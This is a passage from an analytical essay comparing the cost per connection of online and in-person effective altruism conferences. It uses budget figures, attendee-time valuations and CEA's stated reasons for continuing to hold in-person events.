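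Putting a price on an hour makes it possible to combine the two. If an hour of an attendee's time is worth *w* dollars:

full cost per connection = (cost per person + hours × *w*) ÷ connections per person

Nobody has measured the hours, so they have to be assumed. EAGxBerlin scheduled about 28 hours of programme, which makes 24 hours reasonable for a keen in-person attendee. According to *EAGxVirtual a virtual venue timings and other updates*, the online conference ran from 5 pm UTC on the Friday until midnight on the Sunday, or 55 hours, and few people can have attended most of it. Suppose they spent 12 hours there and the event cost $65 per person, the middle of Rodriguez's range. The formats are then equally cost-effective when:

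($880 + 24*w*) ÷ 7.8 = ($65 + 12*w*) ÷ 3.7

*w* ≈ $570

The online event is more cost-effective unless an hour of an attendee's time is worth more than about $570, which is far more than most attendees earn. But the threshold falls to about $117 if people spent 14.4 hours online (60% of the in-person time instead of 50%). Some senior professionals earn that much, and an organisation might value their time at more than their pay.

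The other measures give lower thresholds. The table shows how much an hour would have to be worth for in-person conferences to be more cost-effective, assuming 24 hours in person and $65 per online attendee.

| Hours spent online (assumed) | New connections | Impactful connections | Impact points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Online always wins | Online always wins | $200 |
| 12 | $573 | $307 | $78 |
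| 14.4 | $117 | $96 | $45 |

Using $80 for the online cost lowers these thresholds by only 4 to 6%. The choice of measure matters much more. If the measure is impact points, an in-person conference could be the better use of a fairly ordinary professional's weekend, although that column relies on the 0.4 figure and so has all its weaknesses.

Travel time, by contrast, favours EAGxVirtual. The calculation assumes that in-person attendees spend no time getting to the venue, which is roughly true for someone who lives in Berlin and goes to EAGxBerlin. Someone who travels six hours in each direction gives up 36 hours instead of 24. If the alternative is 12 hours online, EAGxVirtual does better on all three measures, whatever an hour of their time is worth.

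## What in-person events have cost since, and what CEA did

The 2023 estimate compared EAGxVirtual with in-person conferences held during an unusually expensive half-year. CEA and local organisers have since made in-person conferences much cheaper on average. Nobody appears to have published the cost of any later online edition, so the 2022 figure of $50 to $80 per person still has to serve as the estimate for all of them.

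### Cheaper conferences

EA Global cost $1,500 to $2,500 per person in 2022 and 2023, mostly because of venues and food. In London in 2023, these made up about £1.27 million of a £1.95 million budget. Few venues in a big city can hold 1,500 people, and most of those require organizers to use the venue's own caterers, who set a minimum spend. In Boston that year, the minimum was $540,000.

CEA responded by cutting two of the dinners, dropping a stage in Boston, taking production work in-house and negotiating harder. Venue and catering costs in London fell from $1.7 million in 2023 to $800,000 in 2024, with about 100 fewer attendees. Across all EA Global conferences, the average gross cost per attendee fell from about $2,000 to $1,600, and the net cost from about $1,900 to $1,300. Roughly a quarter of the fall in net cost came from attendees paying more rather than from CEA spending less.

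London 2025 cost even less, at about $850 net for each of its 1,596 attendees, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*. The event's LTR of 9.07 was the highest CEA had recorded for an EA Global, so the lack of dinners doesn't seem to have bothered attendees much. But London was also the cheapest EA Global of 2024, when the Bay Area conference cost about $1,900 per person. Comparing $850 with the 2024 average therefore exaggerates how far costs fell in a year.

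In-person EAGx conferences are the better comparison for EAGxVirtual, and they were already cheaper. Their average net cost fell from about $845 in 2023 to $580 in 2024. Smaller venues are easier to find and negotiate with. The Copenhagen team, for example, got 45% off its venue contract in 2024, saving about $93,000.

Some organisers had lower costs per attendee in 2025. Herbert reported in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* that the event cost €387 per attendee for 517 people, down from €586 for 380 people in Utrecht the year before. He credited professional marketing, which he thought had attracted more people to share the fixed costs. Most of the fall does come from the larger attendance. Utrecht's total budget spread over 517 people would have been about €431 each, which accounts for €155 of the €199 saved. It's less clear that marketing caused the larger attendance. When a reader asked, Herbert guessed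 that it explained 20 to 50% of the growth in applications, and only about 2% of survey respondents who named a source credited the Instagram ads.

Not every conference got cheaper. Hutton and Loughhead's *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* reports a cost of US$452 per attendee, up from $433 in 2024 and $382 in 2023, excluding travel support. The cost rose even though the organisers have been able to reclaim sales tax since 2024, which saves them about 10% on most expenses.

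There appear to be no cost figures yet for any 2026 conference. *David Solar's Quick takes* (Solar, 2026) said that EA Global: London had more applications than the year before and looked set to be the biggest so far, but didn't mention its budget. In autumn 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism was still telling applicants that its events cost $500 to $2,000 per person, more than Amsterdam and Australasia reported.

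### What a connection costs now

The table shows each event's cost per attendee divided by the average number of new connections its attendees reported. The figures for Amsterdam use an exchange rate of $1.17 to the euro.

| Event | Cost per attendee | New connections per attendee | Cost per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global, 2023 average | $2,032 | 9.72 | $209 |
| EA Global, 2024 average | $1,558 | 9.05 | $172 |
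| EAGxLatAm, January 2023 | $1,089 | 9.68 | $112 |
| EAGxCambridge 2023 | about $560 | about 8.4 | $67 |
| EAGxAustralia 2023 | about $460 | 7.31 | $63 |
| In-person EAGx, 2024 average | $580 | about 9 | $64 |
| EAGxAmsterdam 2025 | $453 | 10 | $45 |
| EA North 2025 | $68 | 4.56 | $15 |
| EAGxVirtual 2022 | $50–80 | 3.7 | $14–22 |

The Amsterdam conference cost about €39 ($45) per connection, which reduces EAGxVirtual's advantage to roughly two- to threefold if online costs and connections haven't changed since 2022. Amsterdam was one of the largest EAGx conferences of recent years, so the comparison is favourable to in-person events. Against the 2024 average of $64 per connection, EAGxVirtual keeps a threefold advantage even if it costs $80 per person.

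The change matters more for someone who could attend either kind of event. In 2022, sending that person to an in-person conference instead of the online one cost about $195 per extra connection. With Amsterdam's figures it costs much less:

($453 − $80) ÷ (10 − 3.7) ≈ $59 per extra connection

A funder who valued a connection at $100 would have picked the online place in 2022 and the Amsterdam place in 2025.

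Counting attendees' time shifts the balance further. Suppose again that people spend 24 hours at an in-person conference and 12 at an online one costing $65 per person. In-person conferences in 2022 were more cost-effective only if an hour of an attendee's time was worth more than about $570. The threshold for Amsterdam is about $33, well below what many professionals earn. This holds only for people who live nearby. For someone who spends another 12 hours travelling, the online event is still more cost-effective, however much an hour is worth.

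The one-day EA North is the only event in the table that matches EAGxVirtual. *12x more cost-effective than EAG*, its organiser's account, describes how 35 people met in the north of England for £1,765, including £600 for 30 hours of the organiser's own work. That came to £50 per attendee and £11 per connection, compared with £130 per connection at the average EA Global in 2024. The organiser admitted that the title was a bit cheeky, since an EA Global isn't just a scaled-up local meeting, and wasn't arguing for abolishing the large conferences.

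Other small events suggest that costs this low are possible but not typical. In a comment on the same post, an organiser from EA Finland said a three-day retreat for 32 people cost €134 each. Attendees reported an average of 5.2 people they would now be comfortable asking for a favour, or about €26 per connection before participants' fees. But a one-day EA Summit in Chile cost $195 for each of its 87 attendees (Sargent, 2025, *EA Summit*). To match the online conference's $22 per connection, they would have needed to make nine connections each, twice as many as people made at EA North.

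Local events also can't replace what many attendees most needed from EAGxVirtual, because someone in a country with few other effective altruists gains little from a cheap meeting in Sheffield.

### The same event at three prices

Organisers calculate these figures in different ways, which can change the results considerably. EAGxLatAm 2023's organisers reported 1,079 new connections at $225 each, having halved the total number of connections, though their footnotes don't mention this. CEA's usual method multiplies the 223 attendees by their average of 9.68 connections, giving 2,159 connections at $112 each, as in the table. Leaving out travel grants, as the Australasian organisers do, would reduce the cost per connection to $59, because grants made up almost half of the $242,732 budget.

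Hutton and Loughhead count both ends of a connection, as they understand other EA Global and EAGx organisers do. Their predecessors' *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023* gave $63 per connection after adding travel grants and subtracting ticket income. Direct spending alone was about A$160,000 for 279 people, or A$573 each, close to the A$577 in the 2025 retrospective. Counting only direct spending, a connection would have cost about $52.

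At EAGxCambridge, a connection cost £53 with the core organisers' pay included and £43 without it. CEA left salaries, software and office space out of its published EA Global costs for 2023, and said that including them would add about 25%.

Staff time could be an even larger share of the cost online, where there is no venue or catering to pay for. It isn't clear whether the estimate of $50 to $80 per attendee for EAGxVirtual includes it. The team behind EAGxAustralasia 2025 expected to spend about 1,580 hours on the conference. If EAGxVirtual took as many hours, at an assumed $30 an hour, and the estimate included none of them, staff time would add about $53 for each of its 900 attendees. A connection would then cost about $36 instead of $22, not far below Amsterdam's $45. An itemised budget for a single online edition would show whether staff time was included.

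### Bigger online events, but no budgets

No such budget seems to be public. For the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions there is no published cost per attendee, average LTR or count of new connections. The 2023 edition has a *Progress Open Thread*, but it contains only a few anecdotes, which can't be used to calculate a cost per connection. One attendee may have learned more from a conversation about food systems in Southeast Asia than from any other at an EA Global or EAGx. Another wrote to almost everyone in an affiliation group and was surprised by how many replied.

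Attendance is better documented. More than 1,300 people joined EAGxVirtual in 2023. CEA counted 1,230 attendees at its virtual events in 2024 and 2,630 in 2025, the year EA Connect replaced EAGxVirtual. Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, called EA Connect the largest event CEA had ever run, so it must have drawn more than the 1,596 people who attended the London conference.

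Online conferences probably get much cheaper per person as they grow, because another viewer costs almost nothing. At $80 per head, the 2022 event cost about $72,000. If the 2025 programme had cost the same, each of its 2,630 attendees would have cost about $27, and they would have needed to make an average of 0.6 new connections to match Amsterdam's cost per connection. At $80 per head, they would have needed 1.8. The main reason to doubt that they matched the 2022 average of 3.7 is that newcomers at EA Connect could book one-to-one meetings only with mentors. But even with half that average, each connection would have cost less than at Amsterdam.

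In its 2025 growth model, CEA sorts people into tiers by how involved they are. It puts attendees of virtual events in the lowest tier it reports, "exploring" effective altruism, along with newsletter subscribers who clicked a link during the year. EAGx attendees are one tier higher and EA Global attendees two. CEA seems to have counted attendees of the 2024 online conference in the lowest tier, although the event still had the EAGx name. The tiers reflect CEA's judgement about who attends, based partly on how selective each event is, so they don't show that an online conference does less for a given person.

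### Why CEA kept meeting in person

In 2023, after CEA explained why EA Global was so expensive, a reader suggested more online conferences. Eli Nathan of CEA's events team agreed they were worth exploring, and said if CEA cared only about connections per dollar, "virtual conferences might be all that we do". He thought that would be a mistake. Online attendees made about half as many connections, and he suspected they were much less likely to make big career changes. His example of such a change was someone dropping out of a PhD because of EA Global in London.

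Nathan said that CEA should roughly aim for plan changes per dollar, adjusted for impact, but that it had no particular measure of this and in practice tracked connections, attendance and other easily counted things. So the main argument against moving online depends on an outcome that CEA wasn't measuring well for either format. In February 2026, Zach and Oscar wrote that CEA still needed better evaluation to judge its overall cost-effectiveness.

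Amsterdam cost almost six times as much per person as EAGxVirtual's $80, so it would produce more plan changes per dollar only if its attendees were more than about six times as likely to make one. For London 2025, at $850 per person, the threshold is about eleven times. In Rodriguez's survey of the 2022 events, in-person attendees earned a little under three times as many impact points as online ones. That supports Nathan's intuition about the direction of the difference, but the gap it found is too small to offset the higher cost. The sample was so small, though, that the survey could have hidden a large enough gap by missing a few career changes.

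In *Friendship is Optimal*, Emrik (2022) went further and argued that CEA should move almost all of its conferences online and stop counting connections. Emrik argued that people who meet at a conference usually fly home to different places and keep in touch online anyway. Many new friendships won't survive the small obstacle of switching to a channel the friends aren't used to using together, so Emrik thought it better for them to meet where they will keep talking. Emrik also considered the number of connections a poor guide to their value, because a closest friend can matter a thousand times more than a typical connection.

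The point about habit seems right to me, but it's a better argument for permanent online meeting places than for an online conference. Emrik's own experience illustrates this. The hosts of an online event for about 60 people in a virtual coworking space hoped that some would come back to work there, but only one or two did. A three-day EAGxVirtual could easily have the same problem.

Rodriguez, replying as OllieBase, accepted that online events were worth running, largely because many people can't afford to attend in person. But he said they scored lower on both LTR and new connections, and that he and many others found online conversations more draining. He also didn't see why liking online events meant cancelling in-person ones: "you can have more of both!" He expected people who make more connections to end up with more close friends. Emrik then backed away from the headline proposal,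 saying the aim wasn't to reduce in-person activity, and asked for conferences to direct people towards online spaces where they could keep meeting.

A later project looked for an online product that could do this at scale. The target was to produce about as many connections in a year as one EA Global, roughly 10,000 after adjusting for quality. *Supporting online connections* concludes that none of the ideas met that target, and favours aiming for jobs and collaborations even if that means fewer connections. An online conference could come close in raw numbers. If all 2,630 virtual attendees in 2025 had averaged 3.7 connections, as people did in 2022, the total would have been about 9,700. The mentoring rule makes that unlikely, and the quality adjustment might lower the total a lot.

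CEA did try running more of both. In late 2024 it planned an online EA Global for the following year, and in December 2025 it ran EA Connect. In 2025 it also expanded its one-day EA Summits from three to nine, and their attendance rose from 409 to 1,095. Summits and EA Connect serve similar newcomers, and CEA's growth model puts both audiences in the same tier. The calendar for the end of 2026 has five summits and no online conference. CEA may have decided that a cheap one-day event in person introduces people to EA better than a nearly free online weekend, but it hasn't published the figures needed to check this.
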